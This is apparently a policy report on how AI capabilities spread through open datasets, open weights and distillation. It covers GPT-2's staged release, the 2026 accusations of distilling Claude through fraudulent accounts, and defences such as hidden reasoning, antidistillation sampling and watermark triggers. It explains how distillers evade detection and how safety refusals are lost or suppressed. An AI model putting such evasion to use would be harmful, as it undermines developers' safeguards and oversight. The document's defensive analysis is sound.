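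Books3 followed a similar course. In August 2023, its host website removed it at the request of a Danish anti-piracy group, but copies continued to circulate through file-sharing networks. By then developers had been training on it for years. Biderman and colleagues list a 2021 paper from NVIDIA and Microsoft as using Books3, and a US court found in 2025 that a co-founder of Anthropic had downloaded it early in 2021. Deleting the public copy couldn't affect private copies or models already trained on it. By January 2022, the Pile as a whole was available from a community mirror as well as its official site, and anyone with the processing code could rebuild much of it from the original sources.

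Withdrawing a dataset does deter some people from using it. Companies with lawyers will usually avoid a dataset that its owner has withdrawn, and newcomers may not know where to find a copy. But withdrawal mostly deters careful users, who are not the ones a policy against misuse is meant to stop.

Larger corpora might be somewhat easier to recall. The Pile fits on an ordinary hard drive, but few people have 100 terabytes of spare storage, so there may be only a handful of complete copies of a dataset like RedPajama-v2. However, hardly anyone needs all of it. For *UltraX*, researchers downloaded ten of its web snapshots and trained on 20 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the full dataset.

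## Smaller models

A developer can keep its dataset private and still release a small model trained on it. Anyone who downloads the model gets some of the benefit of the data and can see how the developer built the model. Cottier thought smaller open-weight models were only moderately important to diffusion cascades, but he was writing in 2022, when much less open research started from weights others had released.

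### What an open model is good for

An open model's released files specify its design exactly, including details that a paper might leave out by accident, because the model wouldn't run properly without them. For example, Inkling is an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, confirmed from its released configuration that it normalises its embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) in a separate step. Thinking Machines writes that Inkling's mixture-of-experts design largely follows DeepSeek-V3, another open model. DeepSeek had also described that design in a paper, so Thinking Machines probably didn't need the weights to follow it.

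Small models also let developers test training methods with much less compute. Under the revised scaling laws, developers increase the training text roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model a tenth of the size needs about a hundredth of the compute. An imitator testing a pretraining method has to train its own small models, and released ones are useful mainly for comparison. But it can test fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by starting from released weights, as the ByteDance-led team that developed DAPO did in 2025 when it used Qwen2.5-32B to work out what was missing from R1's recipe.

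Someone with more chips can use an open model as the starting point for a much longer training run. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the Chinese company Moonshot AI made Kimi K2.5 by continuing to pretrain its earlier Kimi-K2-Base on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images. K2-Base is open-weight, so another company could have done the same. Further training improves a model without making it larger. Engineers can enlarge a model by stacking copies of its layers and training the result further, but developers of the largest models usually train from scratch.

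Developers can also use open models to generate and select training data. Alibaba's QwQ-32B generated the answers in the OpenThoughts dataset, and the s1 team used two of Alibaba's smaller open models to filter its questions. A US advisory lists an American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, among the models that others have distilled.

In reinforcement learning, a model can grade answers that no simple program can check. Thinking Machines trained Inkling with two such graders. One compared each answer with a checklist of what a good answer should contain, which the model being trained can exploit by listing many plausible facts. The other searched the web and penalised claims it found to be wrong. The company doesn't say which models did the grading, so this isn't a documented case of an open model grading a larger one. It does recommend Inkling-Small, a cheaper model in the same family,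 for grading and for generating other models' training data. Cost matters because Inkling produced more than 30 million answers during reinforcement learning. Grading each of them once at a tenth of a cent (an invented price) would cost more than $30,000.

### Inkling and Kimi K2.5

Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines had used data from open models, including Kimi K2.5, in Inkling's "final training phase". After pretraining, the company says, it fine-tuned Inkling on examples that Kimi K2.5 and other open-weight models had written, then moved on to reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning took a small fraction of the compute. Axios' description is defensible, since everything after pretraining can be called the final phase, but the company used the other models' data at the beginning of that phase.

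Thinking Machines still had to pay for pretraining, the main expense of building Inkling, even though it used examples from Kimi K2.5. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, uses 41 billion of them for any one token, and was pretrained on 45 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, this took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, around 35 times as many as GPT-3. The K2.5 examples probably saved the company some work in getting the model to a level where reinforcement learning could begin, but it published no comparison with a version trained without them, so outsiders can't tell how much. The company also had several open models to choose from, so Moonshot could hardly have delayed Inkling much by withholding K2.5 alone.

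The teacher, Kimi K2.5, is also large, with about a trillion parameters, and is roughly equal to Inkling in ability. In the company's own results, Inkling scores 77.6% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, against 76.8% for K2.5. Inkling is well ahead on Terminal-Bench, another coding test (63.8% against 51.3%), and behind on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, when both can use tools (46.0% against 50.2%).

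The case shows that models spread from China to the United States as well as the other way. An American company with enough money to train a model of this size took its expert design from one Chinese developer and some of its first fine-tuning data from another, and secrecy at American laboratories would not have prevented either.

### How much open weights speed up progress

Cottier guessed that two open releases, Meta's OPT-175B and BigScience's BLOOM, would together advance language models' performance on downstream tasks (particular applications such as translation or answering questions) by half a month, with a 90% interval of zero to two months. He expected them to have almost no effect on the more basic abilities that models gain from pretraining with more compute and data.

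He did think wide access to open weights would at least double the amount of relevant research, since running a model costs far less than training one and some kinds of research need the weights. His estimate was low mainly because researchers had alternatives. OpenAI's interface already allowed many of the same experiments, and another comparable model, GLM-130B, came out in August 2022. He also thought basic abilities depended on engineers, chips and data, which studying a finished model doesn't provide.

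The estimate of half a month now looks much too low for open models taken together. The s1 team needed about 7 chip-hours to turn Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct into a good reasoning model. Alibaba says it trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, so pretraining the 32-billion-parameter version took up to 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a reasonable speed for an H100, that is about 2.4 million chip-hours. Few universities could have paid for that, and without open weights they could not have run the experiment in this form, because an interface that only returns answers would not have been enough.

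The estimate may still be about right for a single release. If ten similar models are available and one developer withholds an eleventh, researchers will use one of the ten. Cottier was asking about two particular models, and his reasoning about alternatives applies even more strongly today. A policy covering one company would therefore achieve very little, while one covering nearly all open-weight developers could slow outsiders a great deal.

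Cottier's view of basic abilities has held up less well, because reasoning doesn't fit neatly into either category. It is a general ability, but models gain much of it in the training that follows pretraining, and open weights help most with that later training. Thinking Machines reports that Inkling's scores on a mix of reasoning tests kept rising throughout reinforcement learning. Cottier could still be right if this training, like the s1 examples, mostly draws out what the model learned in pretraining. He also seems right that the weights of a weaker model are of limited use to the leading developers, who have stronger models of their own.

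Cottier rated smaller models only 3 out of 5 because an imitator normally had to train the large model from scratch and because papers already described the designs. Most very large models, including Inkling, are still trained from scratch. But the leading closed developers disclose less than in 2022, so outsiders depend more on companies like DeepSeek that release both papers and weights. A rating of 4 would probably be fairer now, mostly because of what open models contribute after pretraining.

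### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in four sizes and released only the smallest. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It also withheld the training data. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe how OpenAI then released the rest over nine months, while others were already copying the largest model:

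| 2019 | OpenAI's releases | Replications of the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million, plus sample outputs from all four sizes | |
| June | | A student in Munich reports a replication but decides not to publish it |
| August | 774 million | Students at Brown University publish theirs |
| November | 1.5 billion | |

The student in Munich was Connor Leahy, who later co-founded EleutherAI. His account, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, describes free access to Google's AI chips and problems the documentation didn't cover, which he had to solve by trial and error. He intended to release the model but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

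The Brown team went ahead. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues write in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no experience of language modelling did the work, using about $50,000 worth of computing from Google. They collected their own version of OpenAI's dataset by following links that Reddit users had voted for. Their model's prediction error was similar to GPT-2's on most of the datasets they tested. The team argued that many others could do the same, and that people trying to detect machine-written text needed a model like this.

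OpenAI's small models helped the students only a little. They took the encoder, which converts text into tokens, from the small GPT-2 release, but most of their code and hyperparameters came from Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. If OpenAI had released no small models, the students would have needed another encoder but could still have used Grover's code. This was an early diffusion cascade, and the most useful artifact came from a group that had also been cautious about release.

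OpenAI withheld the largest GPT-2 model for nine months, but anyone could download a close equivalent after six, so the last three months of the delay achieved little. An equivalent of GPT-3 took almost four times as long to appear, and Meta spent about 120 times as much on compute to match GPT-3 as the Brown students needed to match GPT-2. Withholding the largest model seems to work much better when that model is expensive to train.

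It is unclear whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI monitored online forums and found some talk of misusing GPT-2, but this had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little technical understanding. OpenAI could not observe what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. The delay did give outside researchers time to study the model. Four organisations worked with OpenAI on questions such as how terrorists might use it and how well people could spot its writing. Solaiman and colleagues admit that after describing GPT-2 and releasing a small version, OpenAI could no longer rely on obscurity, because "motivated actors can still replicate results".

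### Ways to restrict release

Developers have several alternatives to publishing everything at once:

| Option | What an imitator loses | What legitimate users lose | What the developer can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release by size | The strongest model as a teacher or starting point | The best performance, and research on problems that appear only at scale | Only the sizes it hasn't released |
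| Approved access | An easy download, unless an approved user leaks the weights | Time, and any access at all for people without the right credentials | Permission to use the model, but not the copies |
| Hosted access only | The weights and the exact design, but not the outputs | Private use, unrestricted fine-tuning and research on the model's internals | Future access, but not outputs already collected |
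| Release only when a substitute exists | Very little, because it can use the substitute | Early access to anything new | Nothing after release |
| Keeping back the base model | A more flexible starting point | Research on what later training changes, and some adaptation to new languages | Only the base model |

Qualifying models for release by size makes sense only if smaller models are clearly weaker, which was true of GPT-2 but isn't always true now. Inkling-Small has less than a third of Inkling's parameters but nearly matches it on several tests, scoring 77.4% on SWE-bench Verified against Inkling's 77.6%. It does much worse on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, with 20.9% against 43.9%, but that may not matter to an imitator who wants a teacher model for coding. Thinking Machines also released the larger model first, while it was still testing the smaller one.

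Approved access depends on every recipient keeping the weights safe. OpenAI gave some GPT-2 partners the model under a legal agreement and let others generate text through a secure interface. It found that each agreement took a lot of negotiation and that every extra partner made a leak more likely. In 2023, the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model appeared on a public forum about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Approval can also discourage criticism, since a researcher who publishes embarrassing findings may lose future access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral board to decide who gets early access, which would help with this problem but not with leaks.

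Hosted access protects the weights only if they stay on the developer's servers. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A well-guarded service is still the strongest option in the table, though it doesn't prevent distillation and burdens legitimate users the most. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) warns that too much restriction can delay safety research and hurt speakers of languages that a model handles badly, if nobody outside the company can fine-tune it. It suggests that developers let users fine-tune models through an interface, which the developer could shut off if something went wrong.

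Thinking Machines used the argument from substitutes to justify releasing Inkling. The model card on Hugging Face concludes that Inkling poses no risk of "material uplift" beyond what open-weight models already offer. The company tested versions of the model with its refusals suppressed, which is sensible because anyone with the weights can try to remove the refusals. However, each release raises the baseline for the next one. If developers treat a 5% improvement as immaterial, ten successive releases could compound to a 63% improvement without any of them breaking the rule. A fixed baseline, such as the best open model on a given date, would prevent this drift, but it would also forbid releases that make no difference because somebody else has already published a better model.

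Moonshot seems to have withheld the base model of K2.5. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) offers the post-trained version, which has been through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This is a weak restriction. The s1 team got its results from a post-trained Qwen model, and the K2.5 outputs that helped train Inkling also came from a post-trained model, which writes better examples than a base model does. Withholding the base model mostly inconveniences people who want to run their own post-training from the start, and they can still use K2-Base.

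With all of these choices, a developer can release more later more easily than it can withdraw what it has already released. Kembery and colleagues point out that once people have downloaded a set of weights, they can pass it on anywhere in the world indefinitely. The copies work as well as the original and run without contacting the developer. When Inkling came out, at least five other companies were already offering it on their own servers, so deleting the official download would not have removed it from use. Recalling Kimi K2.5 would be harder still, because Thinking Machines has already trained Inkling on its outputs, and deleting every copy of K2.5 would not undo that training.

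## Outputs of closed models used as training data

Thinking Machines could train Inkling on Kimi K2.5's answers because anyone can run K2.5. An imitator has to buy a closed model's answers, which the developer normally sells to the public by the token. These outputs are hard to restrict because the developer would lose its customers if it stopped supplying them, whereas it can stop publishing datasets or code with little harm to itself.

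### How distillation from a hosted model works

Engineers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. The imitator first chooses prompts, ideally ones that the teacher handles well and the student doesn't. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers. Then it filters them. A program can check a mathematical result or run a piece of code, while another model may have to judge an essay. Finally, the imitator fine-tunes the student on the remaining examples to reduce this quantity:

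loss = −sum of log(probability the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer)

The student computes the probability of each token in the teacher's answer from the question and the answer's earlier tokens. The loss is large when the student assigns these tokens low probabilities, and would be zero if it assigned every token a probability of 1.

In the original form of distillation, the student model is trained to match the probabilities that the teacher model gives to every possible next token. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that hosted models don't provide enough information for this, so imitators train only on the teacher's text. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he says that typical fine-tuning sets contain around a million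 prompts and that good prompts are often the hardest part to get. The answers can be fairly cheap. A million answers of 10,000 tokens each, at an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, would cost $150,000.

Answers that show the reasoning are much more useful for training than bare answers. If the teacher replies only "42", the student has very little text to learn from and no indication of how to reach the answer. A worked solution divides the problem into steps, and the student may be able to predict each step from the ones before. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, solved 57.7% of school mathematics problems after fine-tuning on full reasoning and 5.2% after fine-tuning on answers alone. Part of the gap is probably because a student trained on bare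 answers also tries to answer without any working.

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) note in *Antidistillation Sampling* that distilled models often fail to inherit the teacher model's safe behaviour, such as resistance to attempts to get around its refusals. Distillation therefore matters to people worried about misuse as well as to companies worried about competitors.

### The allegations of 2026

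In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The exchanges broke Anthropic's terms of service, and Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China. The three companies allegedly bought access from resellers that spread requests over many accounts.

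| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would satisfy censors |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents that use tools and computers, coding, data analysis, image understanding |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |

Anthropic says it identified the companies through network addresses and account metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. These details make the accusation fairly credible, but Anthropic did not publish the records behind its conclusions, so outsiders cannot check much of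 it.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI made similar claims early in 2026 and the White House official Michael Kratsios repeated the charge in April. In September, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories and had linked the largest campaign to Alibaba.

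On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI jointly published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory about the copying of American models. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as "the core" of the companies' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data.

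The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the original R1 can't have been trained on GPT-5's outputs.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. A spokesperson said that the allegations had no basis in evidence or law and that distillation is a neutral technique which companies everywhere use, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* reports that the ministry also accused some American companies of abusing their market position by putting overly broad geographic restrictions in their user agreements. Xinhua's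 *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese companies on this pretext. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, relays the objection that the agencies gave no evidence.

The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard, since American companies have disclosed that they distil Chinese models, as with Inkling. But Moonshot had published K2.5 for anyone to download, whereas Anthropic doesn't sell to Chinese companies and says they gained access through fraudulent accounts. The comparison supports the claim that distillation is normal practice, but it doesn't address the complaint about how the Chinese companies did so.

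After DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that it had trained the base model on web pages, which could include text written by other AI models.

### How much distillation contributes

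The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central. But scale only indicates how much text the companies collected, not how much that text improved their models.

Lambert used Anthropic's February figures to estimate how much these outputs could contribute to training. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. If each exchange ran to 10,000–25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150–400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion, and Lambert thinks ten times as much would be reasonable, so this data could have meaningfully improved a model's later training. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed length of an exchange, and at 1,000 tokens each the total would be only about 16 billion.

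Lambert doubts that distillation was a crucial factor, even on his own larger figure. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is only the start of post-training, and some teachers' answers unexpectedly make a student worse. Reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance, and it requires the student to generate its own attempts. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, but Lambert thinks the samples were too few to have had a substantial effect.

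Lambert and the agencies disagree about Kimi K3. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train it. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher model because of when the two models appeared. Neither side has published enough to settle this. Anthropic and Lambert also both have interests in the wider dispute. Anthropic competes with these companies and uses distillation as an argument for restricting chip exports, while Lambert works on open models and relies on synthetic data himself.

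Controlled experiments give some support to each side. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained models from several families on the same mathematics questions, some by distillation from a teacher's answers and others by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone did better than distillation in every case but one, which agrees with Lambert's view that distillation isn't the main source of reasoning ability. But distillation followed by reinforcement learning did best in models with up to 3 billion parameters, the only ones small enough for the team to combine the two methods.

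The team explains this with a measure called pass@k, the probability that a model gets a question right at least once in k attempts. Distillation raised pass@k for large k more than reinforcement learning did, so it widened the range of problems that the student could sometimes solve. Suppose a student has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on any one attempt. With GRPO, the algorithm from R1, it learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. In a group of 16, the chance of at least one right answer is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%. If distillation raises the student's chance to 5% per attempt, the chance that a group contains a right answer for reinforcement learning to build on rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%.

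This suggests that distillation is a useful head start, but it is unclear how much it would help a model hundreds of times bigger. Measuring that would take two training runs of a large model, identical except that one uses a closed model's outputs. A company that has run this comparison has little reason to publish the results.

The teacher also doesn't have to be closed, because the OpenThoughts project did well with the open-weight QwQ-32B. Lambert says the best teacher is often a smaller and surprising model. He expects outputs from the best closed models to help most when a developer moves into a field where those models are far ahead, such as advanced physics problems. If he is right, successfully blocking distillation would delay imitators in a few new fields but make little difference in the many where an open teacher is good enough.

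Companies differ in how much they need the data. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, Kevin Xu argued in June 2026 that independent laboratories distil because they lack good data, while laboratories inside large technology companies can use data from their parents' other businesses. He noted that Anthropic had not caught any laboratories in the second group. Three months later, Anthropic attributed its largest case to operators linked to Alibaba, one of China's biggest technology companies. Having plenty of data evidently doesn't remove the incentive to distil, though Alibaba might still manage better without Claude than an independent laboratory such as MiniMax would.

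On this evidence, distillation probably saves these companies time and money, but the public evidence falls well short of supporting the claim that it is the core of their work. Lambert calls it a shortcut to more compute. A company that can't buy enough chips to generate its own synthetic data can pay for answers from a model running on somebody else's chips.

### Hiding the reasoning

Developers now mostly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning because it makes the best training data. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1. Google initially showed users Gemini's reasoning but later withdrew it, and Lambert thinks fear of distillation was the likely cause. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now typically return a summary of the reasoning with the final answer.

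Hiding a model's reasoning deprives ordinary users of a way to check its work. A programmer who gets a wrong answer can't see which step went wrong, and a scientist can't tell whether the model considered an alternative. Researchers lose more, because a project like s1, which relied on reasoning that Gemini showed openly, would now need a different teacher model.

Summaries may not protect much. Javaheri and colleagues trained a student with 3 billion parameters on approximate reasoning they had reconstructed from a teacher's summaries and answers. Right after distillation, it did worse than a student trained on the full reasoning, but there was essentially no difference after both went through reinforcement learning. The team got similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, two closed models whose hidden reasoning it had also obtained. Students trained on summaries from a Gemini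 model improved too, though the team had no full reasoning to compare them with.

The experiments covered only mathematics and small student models, and the team did not test the companies' most capable models. The three companies approved publication of the results. The findings are still awkward for them, because companies have generally judged such defences by the student's performance immediately after distillation, and a serious imitator would keep training it.

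A developer could shorten the summaries or remove steps from the answers. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a request for a proof, which might come from a mathematician or from someone collecting training data. Leaving out steps would hurt both. Summaries also reduce the risk that a model reveals passwords or other secrets from its hidden reasoning.

Refusing to answer makes more sense in a narrow field that is dangerous in itself. Claude Fable 5 blocks cybersecurity queries, which reportedly stopped a rival from using its outputs to make the rival's own model better at hacking. The block also affects security professionals with legitimate questions, but it doesn't change the answers everyone else gets.

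### Answers designed to be poor training data

Instead of hiding the reasoning, a developer can alter it so that a student learns less from it. The method in *Antidistillation Sampling* does this while the teacher is writing. The developer doesn't know which student an imitator will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. It makes a second copy of the stand-in with slightly worse weights. If the worse copy finds a token more likely than the original does, training on that token would tend to make a student worse, so the method counts the difference as the token's harm. It then gives each possible next token a score:

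score = log(probability the teacher gives the token) ÷ temperature + λ × harm

Tokens with higher scores are more likely to appear in the answer. The temperature sets how random the choice is, and λ sets the strength of the defence. If λ is zero, the teacher picks tokens normally. As λ grows, the teacher more often picks tokens that are plausible but bad to learn from.

Savani and colleagues tested this defence on mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The teacher could still answer about 70% correctly, while a student trained on its answers did worse than it would have without distillation. Achieving the same effect only by making the teacher's word choice more random reduced the teacher's accuracy to 20%.

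Seventy per cent is much better than 20%, but few customers would accept a noticeably less accurate model to protect the developer's trade secrets. The defence also runs the stand-in twice for every token, which adds to the cost of each answer. Its effect doesn't seem to last when students are trained further with reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues applied the defence at three strengths, which cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths, the students almost caught up with students of an undefended teacher after reinforcement learning. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, but it also made the teacher useless. The team thinks even the 10% loss would be too much for a commercial service.

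The reported results for rewriting are better. Ma and colleagues had a second model rewrite the teacher's reasoning to make it less useful for training while keeping the right answer and a coherent argument. A student that reached 57.7% accuracy with the original reasoning reached only 8.6% with the rewritten version, so rewriting removed nearly all the benefit of seeing the reasoning. The teacher's own accuracy stayed the same or improved. Rewriting reduced the performance of stronger students more than weaker ones, presumably because they learned the faulty patterns more thoroughly. But the study focuses on students that learn by fine-tuning, and the results for summaries give good reason to doubt that so large an effect would persist after reinforcement learning.

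Other researchers have tried to make the alterations less damaging for readers:

- *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) keeps the reasoning readable. It targets passages in which the model talks to itself, because they contain little information but have a disproportionate effect on training. It made students with up to 32 billion parameters worse. Ma and colleagues consider the effect of removing such passages limited.
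- *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) deals with the risk that an imitator will notice altered reasoning and filter it out. It changes only a few influential parts of each answer.
- *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) trains a small add-on to the teacher, so the developer doesn't have to run a stand-in for every token. It also describes a failure in which the teacher gives the right answer after degraded reasoning. Altered reasoning can contain oddities such as a sudden change of language.

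An honest user who reads altered reasoning to learn from it is in much the same position as the student model. Someone studying for an exam could get a correct answer with a poor explanation and have no way of knowing that the developer had made it poor on purpose.

Rewriting can also watermark the reasoning. Ma and colleagues added an unusual association to it, so that a student trained on it would respond to a certain trigger with a certain phrase. They could then identify such students with a few queries and almost no false alarms. A watermark doesn't prevent distillation, but it could give an accuser better public evidence than account metadata. That evidence would be less convincing if the imitator could remove the watermark by rewording the data or training the student further.

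### Finding and stopping the distillers

A developer can also try to identify distillers and treat only them differently. A single request rarely reveals distillation. Anthropic gives the example of an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, which is innocuous on its own but suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists other signs from the joint advisory, including accounts that run nonstop and new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits.

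Legitimate businesses that automate their work can look like distillers, and even an accurate detector will wrongly flag many accounts if most users are honest. Suppose a developer has 10 million honest accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones used for distillation, and its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the honest ones. It would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 honest ones, so nearly a third of the flagged accounts would be honest. Apart from the 24,000, these figures are invented.

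Monitoring also reduces privacy for all customers. Anthropic used request metadata to trace some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and could presumably do the same to other customers.

Identity checks place the burden on users when they sign up. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because distillers exploited these routes most often. Students, independent researchers and small companies also use these routes to get cheap or special access. A determined company can probably find a reseller with verified accounts more easily than a student in a poor country can produce the right documents.

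The agencies recommend that developers change the answers they give to suspected distillers. A developer could limit the depth of reasoning, vary the style or quietly send the requests to a weaker model. Since the suspects wouldn't know, they might waste money training on bad data instead of looking for another way to get access. An honest customer flagged by mistake wouldn't know either, and would pay full price for a worse model with no chance to appeal. A wrongly flagged researcher might publish measurements of the weaker model under the stronger one's name. The agencies recommend telling safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes, but this helps only those the developer already knows about.

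Another possible defense is differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a model's outputs so that they reveal less about the model. It has the same basic drawback as antidistillation sampling, because adding more noise increases protection but makes the answers worse.

Developers can see more of a distillation campaign if they share information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all reported distillation of their models, and an imitator that loses access to one can turn to another. Anthropic says that it shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities, and that industry partners who had seen the same actors helped confirm some of its February findings. According to Help Net Security, the agencies want companies to exchange network addresses, query volumes and timing patterns. This is probably the least disruptive of these defences for most users,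 because it doesn't change the answers they get from the models. But the few users whom one company flags by mistake could lose access to all three leading services at once.

Javaheri and colleagues call detection across many related requests a very important direction for future work, but they think existing systems mostly detect campaigns after the fact. Anthropic did catch MiniMax's campaign while it was under way, but MiniMax had already collected millions of answers, and banning the accounts didn't recover them.

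Developers could go further and stop selling direct access to their best models, offering them only inside their own products. Lambert thinks no leading laboratory will risk this soon because too many customers build on that access. He thinks completely blocking distillation is almost impossible and much harder than restricting chips. He also warns in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that loosely describing distillation as an attack could discredit a technique that most model developers use legitimately every day.

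### Outputs that other people already hold

All of these defences act on requests as they reach the developer, so they can't stop honest customers from passing on answers they have already received.

An imitator could buy conversation logs from those customers or from a company that handles their traffic, such as a reseller. Anthropic found one network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. The operator of such a network could keep the unrelated customers' conversations and sell them. There is little public evidence that laboratories buy logs this way, but a developer would find it hard to detect because the requests would come from ordinary customers with real tasks.

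People have openly shared their conversations with closed models for years. Vicuna, an early open chat model, was fine-tuned in 2023 on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a sharing site. For the WildChat dataset, researchers gave people free use of ChatGPT in return for permission to collect their conversations, and published a million of them.

These logs are in some ways less useful than data collected in a planned campaign. They contain many trivial or repetitive questions, few problems at the limit of the student model's ability, and at most a summary of the reasoning. But they supply realistic prompts, which Lambert says are often the hardest part to get. An imitator could take the prompts from the logs and have an open-weight model answer them. Logs from coding agents are richer, because they record the steps an agent took, the errors it met and how it fixed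 them.

The public web also contains outputs of closed models. People post model-written articles, answers and code, often without saying where the text came from, and anyone who crawls the web for pretraining data will collect some of it. A model whose outputs identify it as Claude or ChatGPT may therefore have learned this from web pages, even if its developer never ran a distillation campaign.

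The developer of a closed model cannot practically keep the model's outputs private, because customers pay for help writing software and documents they intend to publish. A service that forbade publication would be of little use to them.

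## Laws and international agreements

A developer can refuse to publish its own code and close suspicious accounts, but it has no power over a chip company that gives away training software, and very little over a distiller in another country. Governments have more power. American law matters most because most leading closed models belong to American companies. It treats an artifact very differently once someone has published it.

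### Export law and published material

The US Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations control exports of goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a product. They exclude unclassified material that its owner has made public without limits on sharing it, including journal articles, talks at open conferences and public code repositories. There are a few exceptions, such as some encryption software, which rem
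 controlled even when public. The regulations also exclude fundamental research, which is work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy conditions.

US export rules can cover unpublished technology and source code, and sharing them can count as an export even if nothing leaves the country. An engineer in California who explains an unpublished method to a Chinese colleague in the same office may be exporting it to China. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule doesn't apply to colleagues who are permanent residents or refugees.

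Most unpublished AI technology can be exported from the United States to most destinations without a licence. A company needs one if the Commerce Department has put the technology on its control list, if the destination is under embargo, or if the recipient is on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that the department considers a threat to American security or foreign policy.

| Artifact | If published | If unpublished |
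|---|---|---|
| Training software | Outside the rules, as with NVIDIA's Megatron Core | Covered, and showing the source code to a foreign colleague can be an export |
| Method details | Outside the rules | Covered as technology, even when someone passes them on in conversation |
| Datasets | Outside the rules | Unclear for general web text, more likely covered for data made specifically to train a model |
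| A smaller model's weights | Outside the rules | Probably covered, but rarely in need of a licence |

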